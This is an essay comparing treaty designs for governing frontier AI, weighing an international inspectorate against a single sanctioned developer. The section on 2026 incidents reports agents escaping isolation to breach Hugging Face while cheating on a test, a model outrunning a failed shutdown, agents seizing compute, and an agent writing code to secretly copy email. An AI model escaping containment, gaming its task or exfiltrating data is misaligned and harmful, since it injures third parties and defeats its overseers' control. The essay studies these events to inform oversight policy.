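Hausenloy and colleagues mention two designs that might work. Cognitive emulation would imitate human ways of reasoning, so that people could predict the system's limits. An open agency model would separate the part of a system that describes the world from the parts that plan and act. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that neither design could compete with an ordinary model given more compute.

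They also observe that humans are human-level systems and have not caused human extinction. This is weak support for the plan, because nobody can copy a person a million times or run one at a hundred times normal speed, and the comparison doesn't apply to systems far more capable than people.

The main difficulty is meeting the standard of proof. Hastings-Woodhouse wrote in September 2025 that nobody could yet make a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. An isolated laboratory would also lose the evidence that comes from public use. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities are discovered only after it is released to a million people. MAGIC would have to employ a great many testers to make up for the lack of public users.

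### Does it matter who builds the system?

Some opponents reject any exemption from a compute limit. They argue that the limit exists because nobody, including an international body, knows how to build systems above it safely. In their view, the body shouldn't make a run above the limit if it might be harmful, and if the run is certainly harmless, governments will want to make such runs for their own projects.

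Supporters of a monopoly can reply that the danger depends partly on how many developers take risks and how carefully they do so. A drafter would set the size limit well below the point at which anyone expects a catastrophe. A single developer that exceeded the limit in small steps and tested each model could learn something while using only part of this safety margin, whereas ten competing companies would use all of it.

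This reply justifies an exemption for models slightly stronger than existing ones, but not for superintelligence, because a single failure there might be irreversible and there may be no intermediate model similar enough to learn from. A treaty could allow the exemption and still ban everyone, including the international body, from building superintelligence until members had agreed on a separate test for it.

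### One project as a single point of failure

If the only developer chooses the wrong approach to safety, nobody else will be working on a better one. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, because it isn't clear which will succeed. This would help if one line of research fails, but not if the board that governs all the teams makes a mistake.

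Whether several projects would be safer than one depends on whether a failure could be contained. Suppose each of five companies has a 5% chance of losing control of a system, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is about 23% (1 − 0.95⁵). If any loss of control means global catastrophe, a single project is safer as long as its own chance of losing control is below that 23%. If other developers could use their own systems to contain the failure, having several projects is an advantage.

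The calculation also exaggerates the benefit of merging. Companies copy one another's methods, so their failures are unlikely to be independent. If all five had the same flaw, the total risk would be closer to 5%, and a merged project with the same flaw would be no safer.

Model theft involves a similar trade-off. Forethought expects a single project to have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to spend on security. But it would also attract more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences were ready, and one successful theft would give a rival the best model in the world.

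### What one secure facility would have changed in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the cybersecurity skills of several models with some of their safeguards reduced. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that agents running on these models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. According to Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Shocked the World When Its AI Agents Hacked Another Company*, OpenAI concluded that the models were looking for answers to the test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents.

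OpenAI tightened its security, but not enough, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026). On 20 September another model got out of a restricted training environment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours.

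A facility like MAGIC's would probably have prevented both escapes, because its computers would have no connection to the internet. The agents might still have misbehaved inside the building, but they could not have reached another company. Forethought's project would be less protected, since it would sell access to its models and operate in several countries. It could, though, keep its newest models at a disconnected site and serve customers from another.

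Containment doesn't address the reason for the July escape. *What OpenAI’s rogue agent really did in the Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes the cybersecurity professor Alan Woodward, who says the agent hadn't gone rogue but had cheated on the task it was given. Safety training may also create new faults. *‘Significant loss of control’* (Hindustan Times) reports that OpenAI disclosed another incident in November, in which an agent wrote programs to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training intended to make models resist malicious instructions caused this. A monopoly would give researchers more time to study such faults, but better containment would not fix them.

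Using a single facility would also put more computing power within reach of a model that escaped its controls. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told a Hindustan Times conference that the July agents took over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure. The one-gigawatt data centre described earlier could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in two and a half hours, three times MAGIC's limit for an entire training run by anyone else. The sole developer should therefore divide its machines into sections that staff can switch off separately, and staff should practise switching them off.

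The incidents weaken the claim that only a monopoly can stop training. OpenAI paused training twice despite having competitors. But both pauses came after its models had escaped, whereas the case for a monopoly depends on stopping before an escape.

They also show a benefit of having several developers. OpenAI published a technical report, outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour, and other companies' disclosures showed that they had the problem too. Under MAGIC's secrecy rules, member states might never learn of a similar failure. The treaty should require the laboratory to report any escape to all member governments within days and let outside investigators examine it.

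### Slow or mistaken officials

Forethought worries that an international project would be bureaucratic and could therefore fall behind its competitors or make mistakes that let an AI take over. To reduce this risk, it proposes leaving day-to-day business to the United States, which would save time but remove some of the checks that made an international project attractive.

Falling behind matters much less if the ban covers every country. MAGIC is meant to be slow, and its members would mainly miss out on the benefits of better AI in the meantime. But if a coalition has a rival outside it, slow decisions use up the lead that was supposed to let it pause.

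A project can still make stopping quick and restarting slow. Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. She compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. A designated colleague would carry out the instruction, and would have no contact with the model while on duty in case the model had learned to manipulate people. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior officials, and the board would decide whether to resume.

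Someone might raise false alarms to sabotage the project, but requiring senior approval for pauses of more than an hour would limit the damage. At $13 billion a year, an hour's stoppage would cost the one-gigawatt developer about $1.5 million, which is little compared with the harm a real alarm might prevent.

Officials also need to hear about problems quickly. In 1959 the US government set up a system for urgent intelligence, and within its first year the time that intelligence took to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one. But at OpenAI in September, the shutdown failed even though the warning came within 15 minutes, so a sole developer should test its shutdown mechanisms as often as its warning systems.

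### Developing helpful abilities first

The sole developer could also reserve only certain kinds of AI for itself. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a monopoly on training runs that are both above a compute threshold and aimed at a dangerous ability. The main such ability is automating AI research or chip design, and another is designing pathogens. Companies could train large models for everything else.

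Governments would then encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change. Such systems could forecast events, compare policies, teach officials about new technology, help people reason about ethical questions, or find agreements that benefit both sides of a dispute. Governments could fund these systems with grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy them, or have the international project build them.

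Better forecasts and faster negotiations would make a one-month pause more useful. They would also give countries outside the project less reason to race, since those countries would already share in much of the progress. A rival government could have some of these tools without harming anyone. For example, the United States and China would both gain if each had an AI that was good at finding acceptable treaties.

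Forethought suggests two ways to enforce the line. Under the stricter one, a trusted company would need permission for each large training run and would accept oversight. Under the looser one, any company could train a large model, but it would be illegal to make one that meaningfully improved the automation of AI research. Only a handful of companies could afford such runs, so the project could audit models during training and place supervisors inside each company.

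Forethought admits that a law could not specify every forbidden ability, and compares this with fraud, which is illegal even though no law can list every way of committing it. But courts usually punish fraud after it has happened. That would be too late if a model had already started an intelligence explosion, so the stricter version seems much better.

Even the stricter version may not work. Somebody could train a permitted model further until it gained a forbidden ability. AI companies may also have already built models that the rule would forbid, since Anthropic's models write most of the company's code. A ban on AI that helps with AI research might therefore cover many ordinary programming tools. A narrower rule could forbid running large numbers of these models on AI research without supervision. Inspectors could check compliance by looking at how companies use their chips.

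### Whether a safe system would keep others from building an unsafe one

Even if the developer builds a powerful system that it can trust, others could still build a dangerous one, so the plan also needs a way to stop them or remove their reason for trying.

Hausenloy and colleagues compare MAGIC to the Montreal Protocol, under which states replaced chemicals that damaged the ozone layer with safer ones. They also cite unleaded petrol, which was less competitive than leaded petrol until governments restricted the older fuel and the newer one improved. Both substitutes did nearly the same job as the originals, but safe AI might not, because ordinary models given more compute would outperform the paper's candidate designs. Substitutes can also have their own faults. The replacements for the ozone-damaging chemicals turned out to be strong greenhouse gases, and in 2016 states agreed to phase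 those down too.

How much the danger falls therefore depends heavily on how much capability people give up for safety. If the safe design worked as well and cost no more, almost everyone would choose it, except those who wanted a harmful system. If it were noticeably weaker or more expensive, companies and armies would have a reason to build the unsafe kind as soon as enforcement lapsed, and the monopoly would only have postponed the danger.

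The developer could also use its system to strengthen everyone's defences or to force others to stop. In the extreme case, the project would become the world government that Forethought considers possible. That might end the acute risk period, but only by giving one organisation lasting power over everyone else. It would be safer for the developer to publish a safe design that others want to use while inspectors keep looking for unsafe projects, but nobody has yet shown that such a design exists.

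### What happens if the project cannot show safety

Hastings-Woodhouse wants a central project to keep open, from the start, the option of abandoning rapid AGI development. The project would have to pass a checkpoint before and after the main training, before using a model internally, and before giving the model more access to data or machines. At each checkpoint, staff would present a safety case to a board of technical experts, and a supermajority would have to approve it. If staff couldn't make the case, the project would stop. She thinks pauses are likely because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make a convincing safety case for them.

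The board would also track whether alignment was proving easy or hard. If models kept deceiving people or exploiting loopholes in their tasks, that would suggest it was hard. Methods that reduced such behaviour and worked equally well on larger models would suggest it was easy. By this measure, the July incident at OpenAI was a bad sign. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that the project should pause if researchers clearly can't develop reliable tests of dangerous abilities in time, even if there is no other reason to pause.

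A sole developer that stopped building new models would then do a verifier's work. The ban on others would continue, inspectors would keep checking data centres, and researchers would study existing models. However, the members would still have expensive chips, trained staff and the weights of the most advanced models, and they could restart the project with a single vote. A verifier enforcing a total ban would have no comparable project to restart.

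The voting rule should therefore favour staying stopped. The Intelsat for AGI draft treaty doesn't list resuming development after a pause as a major decision, so the United States might be able to order a restart alone. If the treaty listed it as one and required six of the nine founders to agree, any four founders could keep the project stopped.

A project with competitors can't safely stop for long unless they stop too, so it needs more than a voting rule. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the American project develop ways to verify an international agreement while still building AI, including controls inside chips. A separate division would follow foreign progress and plan for events such as the theft of model weights or the discovery of an unacceptable risk. If the project then found that it couldn't build AGI safely, it could offer China a mutual halt that both countries could verify. Forethought's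 coalition would need the same preparations. MAGIC's members would already have most of the agreement in force, which is a strong reason to secure worldwide verification before paying for a laboratory.

### A MAGIC author's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, the corresponding author of the MAGIC proposal, campaigned in 2026 to ban superintelligence outright. In his June article for Persuasion, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, he argues that no technical solution in sight would let people keep control of AIs far more capable than themselves. In September, he wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that only slowing development would do nothing to reduce the threat of extinction. He now wants strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and make sure nobody else builds it, using their control over chips to check compliance. He explicitly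 does not want a global regulator.

The change is smaller than it may seem. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had presented MAGIC as one possible scenario, and it would have stopped wherever it couldn't prove safety. If it never found that proof, its members would have lived under much the same ban as the one in Miotti's September article. But MAGIC would have kept trying, while the article sets no conditions under which anyone could build superintelligence.

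*The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply in the same magazine, Persuasion, objects that a ban could block AI that would help against other disasters, for example by designing a vaccine against many viruses. The objection is weaker against Miotti's proposal than against a ban on all frontier training, because he would let other AI development continue. It would be stronger if inspectors could enforce his ban only through a low compute threshold, which would also stop many of the systems he wants to permit.

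The British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September that would ban superintelligence in the UK and require the government to seek an international ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

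## Combining the two mandates and choosing between them

Several drafters have proposed treaties that create both an inspectorate and a laboratory. The laboratory's monopoly needs inspectors to protect it, and governments that have stopped frontier training may later want one careful developer to resume it. The designs differ in which institution starts first and in whether the same governments control both.

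### Belfield's agency, chip agreement and allied project

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes three international institutions in addition to national regulation. An International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor companies and data centres, and help countries gain access to AI. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that the agency had found compliant. The NPT restricts exports of nuclear material in a similar way.

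Belfield argues that states couldn't escape by hoarding chips, because each generation is out of date within a few years. That holds for a state that wants to compete at the frontier, but a covert project only has to reach a fixed level of dangerous capability, and better training methods would let its old chips do more each year.

The development project would belong to the United States, its allies and leading Western companies. Belfield compares it to the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost and get limited access to the technology. The project would train models at guarded sites in the United States. Members would then use the models online, or licensed organisations in each country would receive the weights. The agency could oversee the project, the transfers and the licensed organisations.

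This project could become a near-monopoly without any ban on competitors. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. Companies could buy its older chips and train smaller models. A government could probably defend this arrangement in court more easily than a ban, but companies would keep the millions of chips they already own.

Belfield ranks the allied project against a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. The allied project comes first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are his own judgements, and the way he expects decisions to be made makes the high rank for legitimacy doubtful. He thinks the US government would make the decisions and only consult its allies, because any voting rule could lead to gridlock or let the allies outvote Washington.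 The allies could withdraw, but they would have to leave behind any data centre they had helped to build in the United States.

Belfield also expects the agency and the project to exclude China, and considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. The agency would then inspect only the allies. He hopes the project might later become the main site for inspections under an agreement with rivals. Until then, export controls would be the only part of his plan that restrained Chinese developers.

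### A Narrow Path and a convention with tiers

In Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti and his co-authors, countries adopt laws and create institutions meant to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In Phase 1, international institutions keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. In Phase 2, researchers use the time to develop a science of measuring intelligence and ways to engineer AI that is safe by design. The plan pairs an international commission with a research unit called GUARD.

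The compute needed for a given system would fall about 3.5-billion-fold in 20 years at the threefold yearly rate used earlier, so Phase 0 depends on restricting research as well. The plan tries to stop AI systems from improving other AI systems. In the online discussion of *A Narrow Path*, one reader objected that this rule would cover nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT. Another thought that monitoring large data centres would do little to stop people from developing better training methods. Both objections seem fair over a 20-year period.

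The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* instead divides AI by risk:

| Level of risk | Rule |
|---|---|
| Low | No international regulation |
| Higher | Licences based on common safety standards |
| Very high | Development and use only in a joint international laboratory |
| Extreme | Prohibition until sufficient safety measures exist |

A verifier would handle most regulated systems, and a sole developer would handle a narrow band above them. Someone has to assign each system to a band before it is trained. The laboratory would want as few projects as possible in the prohibited band, so it should have no vote on where the boundary lies. The convention could also set up a council for political decisions, a scientific commission, a monitoring agency and a mechanism for settling disputes.

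### A verifier first and a developer later

A drafter who wants both institutions could set them up in this order:

1. The verifier registers chips, collects reports of incidents and places inspectors in the largest data centres.
2. Once it has shown that it can find hidden clusters, members accept binding limits on training.
3. Researchers publish the tests that a safe design must pass, and reviewers with no stake in the result agree that a design has passed them.
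4. Members vote to create a joint developer, and the limits on everyone else stay in force.

The main reason to set up the verifier first is that it is useful even if nobody ever builds the laboratory. Starting with the verifier also fits how states usually cooperate. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* points out that the rules for civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance grew out of narrow, practical measures. For AI, it suggests reporting critical incidents within about 72 hours.

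Members could test the verifier by hiding clusters and asking it to find them. To show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 90% of such clusters, it would have to find 29 out of 29 (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Even a perfect score would somewhat overstate its ability to detect cheating, since a government that wanted to cheat would probably hide its chips better than one taking part in an exercise.

Starting with the verifier makes the treaty less attractive to countries without an AI industry. ICT4Peace (2026) argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will attract broad support unless the same agreement includes access to AI. Its proposal limits binding rules to the most dangerous systems, following the approach governments took after 2008 to banks whose failure could endanger the global financial system. Until there is a joint laboratory, existing companies would have to provide the access,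 and the treaty could make this a condition of their licences.

A long first stage would also make the laboratory harder to start. After ten years of limits, many people who knew how to carry out large training runs would have moved to other work. A small research unit could preserve some of that knowledge by studying existing models. The unit should not have the right to start frontier training on its own authority, because it could then bypass the safety conditions in the third step.

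### When the same body builds and inspects

*Taking control* would have MAGIC develop advanced AI and prevent others from developing it illegally. A body with both tasks would gain from calling others' research dangerous and its own models safe. Its inspectors would see the methods of companies whose business it might want to enter. Companies have resisted much milder inspections. Belfield recounts that in the 1990s the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared they would expose trade secrets.

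The United States had a similar problem with atomic energy. Its Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until 1974, when Congress gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. But a separate inspectorate loses the builders' expertise, which the consultants of 1946 had wanted to keep. An AI inspectorate would therefore need its own researchers and the right to experiment on the developer's models.

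Separate offices for the inspectorate and the developer don't guarantee independence if the same governments run both. In Belfield's plan, the United States would lead the development project and probably be the most powerful member of the agency inspecting it. The treaty should therefore give the inspectorate its own budget and a head whom the project's largest shareholder can't appoint or dismiss alone. Inspectors should have to wait before taking a job with the developer, and should be paid while they wait.

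Inspectors from states outside the project would be a stronger check because they would have a strong reason to report violations, but they might also spy. Belfield notes that a joint project has to tell its own members when a training run will start and how much compute it will use, and that it could share some of this with rivals without giving up an advantage. Outside inspectors could check those facts and see redacted safety tests without needing the model weights.

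Setting different voting rules for different decisions can also help. On a board of nine, starting a larger training run might require six votes, while any three members could order an inspection. The project's supporters could then never block an inspection that three governments wanted. The rule would lead to some needless inspections, but these seem a minor problem compared with an unnoticed failure in the one laboratory allowed to build dangerous systems.

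Commercial income can undo all of these protections. A reader in the discussion of *A Narrow Path* suggested that GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan easier for the industry to accept. Members who profited would then have a reason to press the inspectors for quick approval. Any income the developer earns should not fund the inspectorate.

### Five questions for a drafter

These questions are in order because an early answer can rule out an option before anyone negotiates its details.

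1. How many actors can build at the frontier? Count those who could reach a dangerous level within about two years if the leader stopped. If there is only one, a sole developer can grow out of it. If there are several in different countries, a monopoly has to close or merge them all, so a verifier is easier to establish. Concentrated chip production helps the verifier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) puts the share of the most advanced AI chips made by one company, TSMC, at about 90%.

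2. Can inspectors detect covert projects now? If they can't find even large ones, a total ban or a monopoly would rest on trust, and a verifier that licenses large runs is the safer start because lawful developers stay ahead. If they can find large projects but not small ones, licensing and a monopoly are both possible. A lasting total ban requires them to find small ones too. A treaty can at least reduce what they have to prove. In If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, development that breaks the limits without the international agency's permission counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever its owners say.

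3. Is a safe design in sight? If there is none, a laboratory has nothing it can responsibly build, and a verifier that enforces a halt is the better choice. If a safe design exists but costs more or performs worse than ordinary AI, a sole developer has its best case, because competitors would abandon the design. If the safe design is just as good, a verifier can simply require every licensed company to use it.

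4. Will the leading states give up their own programmes? If they won't, a supposed sole developer is only one more competitor, and the drafter should ask for inspection and common limits. If they will, both mandates remain open. A promise to stop later is weak evidence, since a state may change its mind as its programme gets closer to success.

5. How much time is left? With a year or two, governments can place inspectors in large data centres and require notice of training runs, but they can't build a new laboratory. Belfield would order the next generation of chips for a pilot and enlarge it before absorbing other projects. If the agreement, the pilot and the first enlargement each took one chip generation of one to two years, this would take three to six years. Taking over an existing company would be faster. With a decade, the verifier can come first and the developer later.

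The table applies the questions to two invented situations.

| Question | Near-equal developers | A clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build? | Five companies in two countries, each with 18% of the world's AI chips | One company, two years ahead |
| Can inspectors detect covert projects? | They can't account for 10% of all chips | They found all 29 test clusters |
| Is a safe design in sight? | No | Yes, but it costs twice as much to train |
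| Will states give up their programmes? | No | Yes, and the leader's government offers to share control |
| How much time is left? | About three years | About ten years |
| Result | A verifier that licenses large runs | A sole developer with a separate inspectorate |

### Near-equal developers and weak verification

With five developers and two unwilling governments, a monopoly isn't achievable. The lack of a safe design would normally favour a total ban, but inspectors couldn't enforce one yet. In the worst case, a single covert project has all the missing chips, and each company has 1.8 times as many. If methods improve threefold a year, the covert project could match a company's best current model in about six months (ln 1.8 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.54 years), and under a ban it could then overtake everyone.

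The verifier should therefore license large runs for now, while requiring advance notice and keeping the right to refuse. It should also use the three years to find the missing chips, because if it kept licensing companies that have no safe design, it would eventually license a dangerous system. If inspectors improve enough, governments can move from licensing to a halt.

A drafter still has to judge how likely the worst case is. If the missing 10% is scattered among thousands of small owners who never filled in a form, an immediate halt would be much safer than calculated. The same calculation also gives an argument for a merger, because together the five companies would have nine times as many chips as the covert project and a two-year lead. Whether that gain would justify a long attempt to change two governments' minds is a political judgement, and with three years left the attempt would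 probably take too long.

Like late 2026, this situation has several developers, two leading countries and no accepted safe design. The other figures are assumptions, and nobody knows how much time is left.

### A clear leader and tested verification

In this case, every answer allows a sole developer, and the expensive safe design is a reason to have one. The quickest way to create one would be to contract with the leading company, under a board on which that company's government can't decide alone. The inspectorate would remain separate and check both the project and outsiders.

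The choice depends heavily on the safe design. If reviewers found a serious fault in it, a total ban would be better until researchers had repaired the fault, and the same inspectors could enforce the ban. The treaty should therefore let members close the laboratory without renegotiating the limits on everyone else.

The inspectors might still miss a hidden cluster despite their perfect score. If they had a 90% chance of finding each one and five governments each hid one, the chance of missing at least one would be about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵). A two-year lead would give the developer time to prepare defences against whatever a missed cluster produced.

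The harder judgement is whether to trust the leader. A two-year lead would let it pause for safety, but could also let it take control of the project once the others had given up their programmes. A drafter who doubted the leader's offer to share control might reasonably prefer a verifier, even though the answers to the five questions point to a sole developer. One test of the offer is whether the leader would put a large share of the chips in other countries before anyone else stopped building.

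### Who argues for which mandate

Most recent public proposals are for a verifier. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty under which a network of national AI safety institutes would audit development above a compute threshold and could pause it. In July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Scher and colleagues want a halt, and Miotti, who once proposed MAGIC, now wants superintelligence banned. Forethought remains the main advocate of a monopoly, which a coalition would run. Belfield wants both a verifier and a sole developer.

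In August 2026, one campaigner for international "red lines", limits that no developer may cross, argued for inspection rather than a joint laboratory. The campaigner thought a "CERN for AI" would most likely be a new public laboratory two or three generations behind the companies, which would do little for safety. A project that stopped the leading companies and merged them would help, in this view, but would be much harder to achieve than a new agency. The campaigner said governments should first agree on red lines and then create an agency like the IAEA to check compliance.

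The argument depends on the assumption that a lack of enforcement and political will hinders AI safety more than a lack of research does. That is plausible for the next few years, since governments have no binding limits to enforce. It is less convincing in the long run, because inspectors can't discover how to make a superintelligence safe. But researchers could do that work in many places, so the need for research is a weak argument for a monopoly.

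On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI that can carry out cyberattacks. According to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*, the body would set standards for containing such systems and keep a register of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. Developers would at first keep frontier models on computers cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight.

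This is a modest verifier, and a 2024 appeal by scientists went further in one respect. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes the body the appeal proposed, which would ensure that states registered models and set tripwires (agreed warning signs), and might later verify that states enforced their own rules. The 2026 letter is more specific about containment, probably because of that year's escapes.

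The computer scientist Yann LeCun did not sign the letter, and has argued that the incidents were mainly engineering failures. The signatories partly agree. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes the letter as calling some of the incidents "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, common containment standards would still be useful, and the incidents would give little support to a monopoly. But if the models were becoming too capable for ordinary containment, standards would not be enough, and governments would need the power to stop training.

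Governments disagreed even about this. CNA reports that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, considered the existing AI Act sufficient to deal with rogue AI. Two days before the letter appeared, the Trump administration stopped blocking American companies from giving Britain's AI Security Institute pre-release access to models for safety tests, though the institute had no power to stop a release.
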